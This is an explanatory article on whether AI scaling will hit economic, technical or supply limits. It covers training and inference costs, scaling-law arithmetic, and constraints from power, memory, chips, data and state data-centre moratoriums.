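# Economic limits and technical limits on continued AI scaling

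## What it means for scaling to stop paying

Scaling in artificial intelligence (AI) means making each new generation of models more capable by training it with more computation and data than the last. Developers have relied on scaling since the early 2010s, and the cost of training each new generation has risen steeply. Scaling reaches an economic limit when the next generation would still be better but would return less than it costs. It reaches a technical limit when more computation no longer makes models better. Either limit would slow progress, but cheaper chips or greater demand can push back only the economic one, so a forecast of AI progress depends a good deal on which comes first.

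### How a model earns the money for the next one

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models available at a given time. It is a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections, each with a numerical strength called a weight. In pre-training, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network makes a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey written with advice from over 100 experts, estimates that this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the developer then refines the model with chosen examples and rewards it for good answers. The computation that produces the model is called the training run, and the developer pays for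 it before any customer uses the model.

Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and every answer also costs money. Customers pay by subscription or by the token, which is a word or part of one. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) lists July 2026 prices of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens for the GPT-5.6 Terra model, and a tenth of that for GPT-5.6 Luna. Advertising also brings in revenue. The money left after the cost of serving customers can fund salaries, experiments and the next training run, and outside investors and commercial partners supply more.

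*A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, describes a cycle in which spending on compute produces stronger models, stronger models attract more users, users bring revenue, and revenue pays for more compute. OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. Friar takes this as a sign that compute brings in revenue, and believes that more compute would have brought in more. But the growth in revenue could instead have caused the growth in compute, since a company with ten times the revenue can rent ten times the machines. The figures also don't show whether the next gigawatt will earn as much as the last one. Friar does describe a brake on the cycle, which is that OpenAI must commit to capacity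 years ahead and releases capital in tranches as demand appears.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model, and by extension the chips that supply it. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to its size and the data and compute used to train it. Bengio and colleagues report that such curves have held across six orders of magnitude of model size, though nothing guarantees that they will continue to hold. Training error is hard to relate to anything a customer would notice, so researchers also use broader measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score per model. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. The best time horizon on software tasks, at a 50% success rate,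 rose from a few seconds in 2019 to 2.5 hours in 2025.

### Three ways to stop

Scaling reaches a technical limit when doubling the compute no longer produces a better model. It reaches a supply limit when more compute would still improve the model and the developer has the money, but nobody can deliver the power, chips or data for the next step in time. It reaches an economic limit when the developer could buy the chips and build a better model, but chooses not to because the improvement isn't worth the cost.

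GPT-4.5 may be a small example of the last case. Bengio and colleagues point out that OpenAI discontinued the model even though its technical gains were in line with the scaling laws. They take this as a hint that more scaling may not always bring proportionate economic value. This is weak evidence, because a company can drop one product for many reasons and OpenAI's total compute kept growing.

Scaling stops paying when the next dollar spent on training returns less than a dollar, allowing for risk and delay. The average return can mislead in both directions. A company that loses money overall may still be right to train a larger model if that model would add more than it costs, and a very profitable company may be right to stop if it would not.

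Risk and delay can make a larger run unprofitable even when success would return more than twice its cost. Suppose, as an invented example, that a larger run would cost an extra $5 billion and, if it succeeded, would bring in $12 billion more profit two years later than the old model would have. With even odds of success, the expected return is $6 billion. An investor who wants 15% a year values that at about $4.5 billion today, so the run does not pay. If chip prices fell by a fifth, the extra cost would drop to $4 billion and the run would pay. It would also pay at the original cost if customers valued the better model enough to raise the extra profit to $14 billion. Neither change would help at a technical limit, because a model that is no better brings in no extra profit.

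The costs of developing and serving AI models are falling. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of about three each year, though the factor could be anywhere from two to six. OpenAI reports that one of its own models helped cut the cost of serving its models by 20%. But falling costs don't by themselves determine whether scaling pays, because developers pass some of the savings on to customers. OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% in July 2026, so customers must buy five times as many tokens to generate the same revenue as before.

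The table sets out what an observer could expect to see at each limit.

| | Capability curve | Prices | Investment | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical limit | Flattens even if spending keeps rising | Compute gets cheaper as demand for larger runs fades; rivals catch up and undercut the leader | Moves from larger runs to research and to serving existing models | A new training method or model design |
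| Supply limit | Keeps rising, at the pace at which new capacity arrives | Chips, power and access to models get dearer | Stays high and flows into power plants, chip factories and data centres | Construction time, or substitutes for the scarce input |
| Economic limit | Would rise with a larger run, but slows because nobody pays for one | Compute gets cheaper as buyers hold back; customers will not pay enough to cover the next run | Falls although capacity is on offer | Cheaper compute, better algorithms, stronger demand or cheaper capital |

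All three look like a slowdown from outside, and the capability curve alone isn't enough to distinguish them. Chip prices and usage help, since expensive chips suggest a shortage and idle chips suggest one of the other two. Real cases will be harder to classify because a shortage also raises costs. The blog post *Why compute might get 10x more expensive* starts from revenue growing tenfold a year at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, while the compute held by AI companies grows threefold. If both rates continued, each unit of compute would have to earn more than three times as much every year, and companies could bid up its price accordingly. The post presents this as a supposition, not a forecast, but it shows how a supply limit can become an economic one, since a training run that is profitable at today's chip prices may not be at triple the price.

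### Warnings since 2018

The fear that scaling will become unaffordable predates the commercial boom. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had grown 300,000-fold in six years, doubling about every three and a half months. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could pay for that growth. Compute per experiment was rising tenfold in about a year, while the price of compute took between 4 and 12 years to fall tenfold. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. Carey started from about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, a system that taught itself the board game Go, and set the ceiling at $200 billion. That was 1% of US gross domestic product (GDP), roughly the share the United States had spent on the Manhattan Project. The ceiling was 20,000 times the starting cost,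 and the trend would reach it in five to six years. A technology company able to spend $20 billion would hit its ceiling in 3.5 to 4.5 years, and even a thousandfold drop in hardware costs would add only three or four years.

This argument is about how much money is available, not whether the experiment would be worth $200 billion. Carey called his dates upper bounds because the trend might halt sooner if AI research proved less economically useful than people expected.

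In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues collected 1,058 research papers and measured how much extra computation each improvement had taken in areas such as image recognition and translation. The best error rate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, was then 11.5%. They projected that getting to 5% would take about 100,000 times more computing and cost around $100 billion, against roughly $1 million for the existing system. A second projection fitted the data about equally well and gave $10 quintillion, so the dollar figures are best read as a measure of how badly the old approach scaled. They did not expect anyone to pay either sum, and concluded that the field would have to find much more efficient methods or see its progress stall.

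Two years later, Lohn and Musser (2022) judged in *AI and Compute*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), that the growth rate could not last long. If it did, the cost of a single leading model would pass US GDP in June 2026, or in May 2027 if compute per dollar doubled every two years. Chip supply would run out sooner, since the CSET brief estimated that by the end of 2025 one model would need every graphics chip in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser also noticed that the largest recent models already fell below the trend line, and they expected growth to slow rather than end abruptly.

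Lennart Heim, a researcher on the governance of compute, repeated the GDP comparison in 2023 with a slower growth rate, which moved the crossing to the mid-2030s. Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, quotes him as saying that for a run costing even 1% of GDP, "the capabilities need to be quite good". His remark is about whether such a run would be worth the money, rather than whether anyone could afford it.

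### What happened to the forecasts

The cost trend that alarmed Carey did break, and progress continued without it. Carey's figures imply that the cost of the largest experiment was growing five- to eightfold a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) found that costs grew roughly threefold a year across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* later put the rate for frontier models at 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 3.1. At 2.4-fold, costs would take about eleven years to rise from $10 million to $200 billion, instead of five or six. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI counts chips and energy for the final training run, while Carey included the experiments before it.

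Compute itself gives a cleaner check. Carey's estimate for AlphaGo Zero converts to about 1.6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. If the old doubling time had held, some model would have passed 10²⁶ operations by about 2020. The first to do so in Epoch AI's data was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Growth is therefore slower than the old trend, but it has not stopped, and Epoch AI expects around 30 models above 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027.

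The early warnings were right that the trend of 2012 to 2018 could not last. They were much less informative about the level at which spending would stop paying off, because a ceiling of 1% of GDP is far more than any company had yet tried to spend. Frontier runs now cost about $500 million in compute, according to the figure Bengio and colleagues use. That is a fortieth of the $20 billion that Carey thought a company might manage to spend, and that his trend would have reached by about 2022.

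Later writers have put more weight on returns. Martens (2024), in *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, a working paper from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, warned of an "economic winter" for AI if productivity gains kept lagging behind investment. He traced training costs from $1,000 in 2017 to nearly $200 million in 2024. The 2017 figure overstates the increase, since AlphaGo Zero cost about $10 million that same year by Carey's estimate, but the worry about returns does not depend on it. CSET returned to the subject in a later brief, which found sharply diminishing gains from larger computing budgets but added that even a small improvement might justify rising costs if it made some valuable use possible. A more recent post, *Slowdown After 2028*, forecasts that funding cannot sustain the current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a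 transformative commercial success by then.

The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, an official assessment, raises this concern. Among the bottlenecks that might slow progress, Bengio and colleagues include the possibility that economic returns from additional compute may diminish. The next generation of models could cost between $1 billion and $10 billion each to train, while consumers' trust in AI is low on average and many firms are struggling to adopt it. If the hundreds of billions of dollars going into AI fail to produce revenue, companies may cut back sharply. Training compute, which has been growing fivefold a year, would then grow much more slowly, and further gains would have to come mainly from better algorithms. No such cut had happened when they wrote, and adoption has since grown. OpenAI claimed more than a billion active users in July 2026, though user counts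 don't measure returns. Bengio and colleagues think chip production is unlikely to prevent scaling at recent rates before 2030, provided that investment continues. They name uncertainty about that investment as a major reason why AI capabilities in the coming years are hard to predict.

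## What each further step in capability costs

Each further step in capability costs more than the last, because equal improvements require multiplying compute by the same factor each time. How much more depends on the scaling law that relates compute to error, and on how quickly better chips and algorithms reduce costs.

### The arithmetic of the scaling law

Researchers usually write the scaling law as L = E + A·C^(−α). L is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token in text it has not seen, and C is the training compute. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because human writing is never fully predictable. A·C^(−α) is the reducible error, and the exponent α determines how fast it shrinks as compute grows.

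Multiplying compute by k multiplies the reducible error by k^(−α), so halving that error takes 2^(1/α) times as much compute. That factor is about a million (2²⁰) if α is 0.05 and about a hundred if α is 0.15.

The smaller exponent comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, which predicts a value of about 0.054. The larger one, about 0.15, follows from a curve that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022 while developing the Chinchilla model. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so its exponent describes the whole loss, while Hoffmann's describes only the part above the floor. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), leaving out the floor can easily understate the exponent by more than a factor of two, which may account for much of the gap between the two values. If so, the figure of a million for halving the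 reducible error is too pessimistic.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0 and the floor is 1.7. Halving the reducible error, from 0.3 to 0.15, would lower the loss to 1.85 and, at the larger exponent, take a hundred times the compute. No amount of compute could halve the loss itself to 1.0, because that is below the floor.

Both exponents were measured experimentally and may not hold under other conditions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the law as a local empirical model because different experimental regimes can have different slopes. Kaplan and colleagues also found that two of their equations contradict each other at model sizes far beyond those they had studied, and they expected their predictions to break down before that point.

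### Small falls in error and large gains in ability

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, argues that the scaling laws are evidence that AI scales poorly, though very predictably. Ord defines accuracy as the reciprocal of loss. On Kaplan's curves, the compute needed rises as the 20th power of accuracy, and the data needed as the 11th power. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required grew this fast. Ord thinks better algorithms don't change this, because they cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year but leave the exponent unchanged.

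Ord considers the Chinchilla curve even worse than Kaplan's, because it bends away from the straight line that a pure power law makes on logarithmic axes. But a floor on the loss would produce such a bend. The Chinchilla curve can look worse than Kaplan's if the goal is to halve the total loss, and much better if the goal is to halve the loss above the floor.

A more serious reply is that small reductions in loss have brought large gains in what models can do. By the essay's figures, compute rose about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. With a scaling exponent of 0.05, each increase lowers the loss by only 19%, yet Ord himself calls each step a very perceptible leap. One plausible reason is that the loss is an average over every token, most of which are easy to guess, so a small fall in the average can hide a large gain on the few tokens that determine whether the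 model solves a hard problem.

Ord accepts that real-world effects may scale much better than the technical measures do. If financial returns rose fast enough with quality, each step could be a better investment than the last. The exponent therefore shows that each step costs more, but not that further steps become unprofitable, because profit also depends on what a more capable model is worth to its buyers.

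### What a training run costs

An Epoch AI study found that the cost of frontier training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016, though this finding doesn't cover current models. On that trend, the largest runs would cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. The study also estimated that hardware made up 47–67% of the cost of developing models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, research staff 29–49%, and energy only 2–6%. Cheaper chips would therefore reduce the total much more than cheaper electricity.

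A chart by Dror Poleg, based on Epoch AI's database and updated to July 2026, shows the cost of the most expensive training run rising roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. That is about twofold a year, somewhat slower than the older trend. But the chart includes only models with cost estimates, and no public estimates of training compute exist for the closed models of 2026, so it could easily be missing a more expensive run.

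The final training run is also a small part of the total cost. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which about $500 million went to the final runs of released models. The rest went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. A company deciding whether to build the next generation has to count most of that spending too, since it can't know in advance which experiments it will need.

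Total compute spending is better documented, although it includes the cost of serving customers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion of compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. These totals don't show what any particular model cost, but they make it unlikely that developers have run short of money for larger training runs so far.

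Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs. Developers can't keep lengthening runs indefinitely, because a very long run finishes with outdated chips and methods. If run lengths stop growing, compute growth could slow after 2027 unless developers train on more chips at once. They would then need more hardware in place before starting a run.

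### The price of one more point

The Epoch Capabilities Index allows a rough estimate of cost per unit of capability. Suppose the compute in the largest run grows fivefold a year, and a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year. Spending on the largest run then grows about 3.6-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.4). If the index rises 15 points a year, roughly its pace since 2024, each point costs about 9% more than the last (3.6^(1/15) ≈ 1.09).

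That increase compounds. If a training run costs $500 million, the next point adds about $44 million. A year and 15 points later, the run costs $1.8 billion and the next point adds $160 million. After two years, the run costs $6.4 billion and the next point adds about $570 million.

These figures describe what a point costs as time passes, while chips and algorithms improve. A developer choosing today between a larger and a smaller run has to use today's chips and methods for both. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result threefold a year, as Epoch AI estimates, then the 15 points came from a 15-fold increase in effective compute, meaning compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. One extra point on the same day then takes about 20% more compute and money (15^(1/15) ≈ 1.20). This increase is more than twice as steep as the one over time, and it is more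 relevant to deciding whether to take the next step.

| Assumption | Yearly growth behind a 15-point gain | Rise in cost per point |
|---|---|---|
| Largest run in Poleg's chart | 2.0-fold in spending | 5% |
| Epoch AI's trend since 2016 | 2.4-fold in spending | 6% |
| Compute grows fivefold, price-performance 1.4-fold | 3.6-fold in spending | 9% |
| Same chips and algorithms, larger run | 15-fold in effective compute | 20% |

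All four rows attribute the whole gain in the index to training, although some of it came from models writing more before they answer. The index is also an estimate. Epoch AI switched it to a new statistical model in November 2026 to get better-justified uncertainty ranges.

A deeper problem is that a point may not represent the same amount of capability at every level. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, built a similar scale from public benchmark scores, then removed six benchmarks that showed signs of having leaked into training data. The order of the models barely changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998, but the price difference associated with a given gain in capability fell by about half under two of three statistical treatments. Zhu concluded that agreement on rankings does not show how far apart the models are. Cost per point depends on those distances, so the 9% is better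 read as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

### Old capability gets cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

Using current and historical prices for running benchmarks, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that a fixed level of performance becomes 5 to 10 times cheaper every year, while the price of running frontier models rises 3- to 18-fold a year. The frontier price rises because newer models are larger and use more computation for reasoning. After restricting the data to open models and adjusting for cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms contribute about a threefold gain a year, in line with Epoch AI's estimate from training.

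*Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps, on data work. At October 2026 prices, running the basic agent cost $8.46 per task with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship, and at most $0.055 with GLM, a Chinese model. GPT-6 Astra therefore cost at least 150 times as much, though price alone is not enough to judge whether its answers were worth the extra money.

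Estimates of how fast existing capabilities get cheaper depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year, and that the rate for other milestones ranged from 9-fold to 900-fold. It later warned that this work left out reasoning models and was unusually vulnerable to training on the benchmarks. In September 2026, it published an estimate of 13-fold a year, based on the cheapest way to reach a given level of performance across models, reasoning settings and token limits.

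Zhu's estimate is much lower. He matched 21,024 posted prices to his capability scale and measured how the price per token changed at constant capability between January 2025 and July 2026. It fell about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Other treatments of measurement error and other sets of benchmarks give central estimates from 29% to 59%. The average list price of the models on sale rose about 7% a year, so the whole fall came from better models entering at prices close to those of the models they beat. All of the estimated fall occurred in 2025. The estimate for January to July 2026 shows no fall, though its interval is wide enough to allow one.

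Part of the gap arises because a study of the cheapest way to reach a milestone tracks the lowest prices, while Zhu averages over the whole range of models on sale. Even his series for the cheapest capable models fell 37% or 57% a year, depending on the threshold, well short of a fivefold drop. The studies also cover different periods. Zhu used list prices, without discounts and without weighting models by use. His token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, so he could not establish whether the price of a completed task rose or fell, and he withdrew an earlier version's per-task result.

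None of these estimates measures the cost of reaching a level of capability for the first time. A thirteenfold fall in the price of last year's capability helps customers who are satisfied with it, but it helps the developer of the next model only where the same improvements also make it cheaper to train and run new models. If compute becomes scarce, Epoch AI expects the two trends to diverge further, with frontier access becoming more expensive and everyday users shifting to smaller models.

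### Paying once or paying at every use

In the early 2020s, developers of language models gained capability mainly by scaling up pre-training, which they pay for once. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, they have relied much more on reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the model attempts tasks and an algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. Models trained this way write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Developers can improve performance by training more or by letting the finished model reason at greater length, which raises the cost of every use.

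In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord compares the gains from inference compute and reinforcement learning compute, using OpenAI's chart of o1's scores on a mathematics competition. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is roughly half the first, so matching the inference gain through training would take about 10,000 times the compute. Ord found later OpenAI models broadly consistent with this ratio. He concludes that developers could afford such large increases in reinforcement learning compute only because they started from a very low base, and that further gains will mostly require more reasoning tokens, which raise the cost of every use.

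By Ord's ratio, letting a model write ten times as much improves it about as much as a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning. In an invented example, that stage of training costs $10 million and an ordinary answer costs one cent. The developer could get the same improvement by raising the cost of training to $1 billion or the cost of each answer to ten cents. Longer answers are cheaper up to about 11 billion answers, which a company with a billion users would reach after eleven answers each. Even then, the developer would probably turn to longer answers, because the next equal gain from training would cost $100 billion.

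Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes both the ratio and its consequence. The horizontal axes of OpenAI's chart have no numbers, and the slopes are based on a few points. In another, much smaller experiment, changing the training algorithm more than doubled the slope. OpenAI also had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was a small part of the total cost. The 10,000-fold figure is therefore plausible for early models but a poor basis for forecasting later ones.

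Epoch AI also argues that high inference costs don't last. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2 has a higher price per token, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs have fallen 5- to 10-fold each year so far, but says the decline might slow because very small models may never be able to do some tasks and cheap models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle.

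This answers Ord on the cost of any given capability, but less fully on the cost of staying at the frontier. A developer has to make money from a new model at today's inference cost, and by the time that cost has fallen tenfold, the developer is selling a newer model that is expensive to run. Better hardware reduces the problem. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while raw compute grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of compute did considerably more of this work.

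The cost per task can also rise because the tasks have grown. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, separates this from spending more on the same task. Spending ten times as much is a fall in efficiency if the task is the same, but not if it is ten times as long. In another post, Redwood calculates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for roughly 3% of what a human would cost, and that this share has not risen as models improved. Half of the attempts at such tasks fail, so the cost per success is closer to 6%, not counting the cost of checking the work. Even so, inference does not yet look expensive enough to make the next model uncompetitive with human labour.

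More tokens don't guarantee a better result either. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) examined agents on 500 coding tasks, where the model rereads a growing context at every step. These tasks cost far more than chat, and the cost varied widely between runs. Runs that used more tokens did not have higher success rates, so a buyer can't treat a larger bill as a sign of better work. This is compatible with Ord's finding that a given model does better when allowed to think more, because an agent that is stuck will often run for longer.

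### Whether scaling needs repeated doublings of efficiency

Chien-Ping Lu has argued that scaling can continue only if efficiency keeps doubling. Under the scaling law, halving the reducible error takes 1/α doublings of compute, where α is the law's exponent. That is 20 doublings if α is 0.05 and about 6.7 if it is 0.15. Each doubling has to come from a larger budget, cheaper chips or better algorithms.

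Suppose a developer started from a $500 million run and efficiency did not improve. At the smaller exponent, one halving would cost over $500 trillion, several times the world's annual output, and Lu would clearly be right. At the larger exponent, it would cost about $50 billion, roughly what OpenAI committed to spend on all its compute in 2026. A very rich company could conceivably pay that, but the next halving would cost $5 trillion. Even at the larger exponent, then, Lu's claim would fail only for the first halving.

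Recent progress has come about equally from efficiency gains and higher spending. Each year, price-performance grows 1.4-fold and algorithms improve threefold, which together raise efficiency 4.2-fold, or about two doublings. Spending grows 3.6-fold a year, which adds slightly less than two more. If the budget stayed flat and efficiency kept improving at the same rate, a halving would take about three years at the larger exponent and ten at the smaller.

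But efficiency gains also cost money, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments. Experiments were part of the nine-tenths of OpenAI's 2024 research compute that did not go to final training runs. A company that cut its experiments to pay for a larger run could do that run sooner, but it might slow the improvements that make the next run affordable.

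## How shortages of power, chips and data turn into costs

When electricity, chips or training data are scarce, developers can usually still get them by paying more or waiting longer. Waiting also costs money; if a dollar buys 1.4 times as much compute each year, chips that sit idle for a year lose nearly 30% of their replacement value. Most shortages therefore raise developers' costs, which makes a supply limit hard to distinguish from an economic one.

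### What Epoch AI expected in 2024

Epoch AI's 2024 report *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated how large a training run each input could support by the end of the decade. Training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the largest run of 2030 would take 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as many as GPT-4's training took. The estimates count chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, then the leading chip for training.

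| Constraint | Assumed supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computation | A run of limited length | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

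The last row is a limit because a larger model has to do more of its calculations one after another, so only so much computation fits into a training run of a few months. Epoch AI concluded that the trend could probably continue to 2030, and expected power to run short first and chips second. But the low ends of the power, chip and data estimates all fall below what the trend requires, so the conclusion depends on supply being near the middle of those ranges. Epoch AI also left open whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

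Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* (2025) reached a similar conclusion but gave more attention to money, describing investment as a key uncertainty that interacts with every other bottleneck. Google DeepMind commissioned the work, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*. The summary puts the cost of a leading training cluster at over $100 billion by 2030 and describes power as unlikely to hold back training before 2028.

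### Power

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models of 2024, on a cluster that needed 27 megawatts. If the trend continues, a training run in 2030 would use 5,000 times as much compute, but Epoch AI expected better chips, less precise arithmetic and longer runs to make it about 24 times as power-efficient. It would then need around 200 times the power, or roughly 6 gigawatts. The 2025 report raised this estimate to about 10 gigawatts. US data centres together used about 20 gigawatts on average in 2024.

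Generating electricity costs much less than buying the chips that use it. According to Epoch AI's 2024 figures, a gas power plant without carbon capture cost about $900 per kilowatt and took less than two years to build, while the chips that a kilowatt could run cost about $17,000. If developers had to pay for all the plants and the gas, even with carbon capture, their hardware costs would rise by about 20%. By 2030 the increase would be 40%, because the price of computation is falling faster than its power use.

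Connecting a new plant to customers takes much longer. New US generators were waiting about five years on average for a grid connection, a new transmission line took about ten years, and a transformer could take two years to arrive. A developer can avoid much of this wait by putting gas turbines next to the data centre. On the 2024 figures, a one-gigawatt site would hold about $17 billion of chips, which would lose nearly $5 billion of replacement value during a year's wait for power. The gas plant would cost about $0.9 billion. Turbine prices may have risen since, but they would have to rise several times over before waiting became cheaper. A developer could avoid the loss in chip value by buying the chips later, but would then give up a year of revenue.

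Gas turbines need pipelines, which can be slow to build. Solar panels with batteries can supply power instead. A developer can also split one training run across several sites, as Google reportedly did for its Gemini Ultra model. Epoch AI expects the connections between sites to cost little compared with the chips.

### States and towns that say no

Local opposition has become a separate constraint. In the summer of 2026, New York adopted the first statewide ban on new data centres, for one year. Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, reported fears among AI advocates that other states would follow with restrictions. By October more than a dozen states were considering a moratorium, according to New Hampshire Bulletin's *Lawmakers say push from public, governor behind new batch* (2026). New Hampshire's Republican governor supports one, so the opposition is not confined to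 Democrats. The share of data-centre bills that created or increased incentives for developers also fell, from about 32% in Bernard's earlier collection to 11% in the 2026 sessions, according to his *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge* (2026), which tracked bills for an environmental justice group.

New Mexico's governor-elect has promised to pause new large projects on her first day in office. Lawmakers there are discussing an 18-month moratorium and a rule that data centres must cover their own energy costs, according to KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026). KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026) reports that at least 18 Colorado cities and towns have passed moratoriums. Virginia could matter more than either state, because northern Virginia has the largest concentration of data centres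 in the country. Lawmakers there proposed moratoriums in October, according to Williamsburg Yorktown Daily's *Virginia lawmakers propose moratoriums on new data centers* (2026).

Most of these measures would raise costs or cause delay without stopping construction nationally, because a developer can pay for its own power or move to another state. The threat of a restriction can also bring projects forward. Arizona suspended its tax breaks for data centres for three years, but officials approved 107 applications before the suspension took effect, according to the state's attorney general, interviewed by Boan in *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027*. She now wants a moratorium too. Because large sites take years to plan, bans on new projects would probably affect the capacity due around 2029 more than the capacity due in 2027.

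### Chips and memory

An AI chip combines processors with stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. Joining the two is called packaging, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does most of it for the leading chips. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, until TSMC expanded capacity. By then memory was running short. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three major memory suppliers have effectively sold out, and the shortage is likely to last through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines and equipment at SK Hynix, the South Korean market leader.

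The four leading US chip designers spent $22 billion on components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Some of the extra spending on memory was because newer chips contain more of it, not because prices rose. Nvidia's B300, for example, has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200.

So far the industry has coped partly by taking memory from other buyers. Manufacturers have shifted production from ordinary memory to the high-bandwidth kind. *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that data centres were on course to use about 70% of the world's memory output in 2026. The price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, according to the blogger Alderson. An AFP story on TechCentral.ie reported that the AI build-out had pushed up the prices of laptops,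 games consoles and phones.

Data centres can't get much more memory by outbidding other buyers. If they already take 70% of all memory, buying the rest would give them only about 1.4 times as much. A new memory factory costs $15–20 billion and usually takes several years to open.

The four designers have much more room to outbid other buyers for processors. They used only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, so they could expand their use several times over by paying more than phone and PC makers. That will get harder as AI chips move to newer manufacturing processes. TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026, and its customers were still asking for more, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

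Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of newly sold AI chips has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. A leading developer can grow faster than that by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of findings, puts the combined share of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at only 20–30% of AI compute in 2025. Taking all of it would increase their share at most fivefold, and after that their compute could grow only as fast as total production.

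### Data

Developers began with text from the public web, which cost them little to collect. In 2024 the largest known training sets held about 15 trillion tokens, while the indexed web held about 500 trillion. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling laws, model size should grow in proportion to data, so 30 times the data allows about 900 times the compute. That would support a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ operations, less than half of what the trend implied for 2030. The 2025 report projected that public text would last until at least 2027 but perhaps not until 2030, and *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that it will run out around 2029.

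Images, video and sound could increase the supply of training data tenfold or more, if training on them improves the abilities that customers pay for. The other main substitute is synthetic data, which models generate. In early 2024 OpenAI's models were producing about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year, more than twice the largest known training set at the time. At OpenAI's July 2026 list prices, generating 36 trillion tokens would cost about $44 million with GPT-5.6 Luna and $440 million with GPT-5.6 Terra. Replacing free text with synthetic text could therefore add roughly 10% to 90% to the $500 million cost of a frontier run. OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices, but each useful example may take several attempts and a check by another model.

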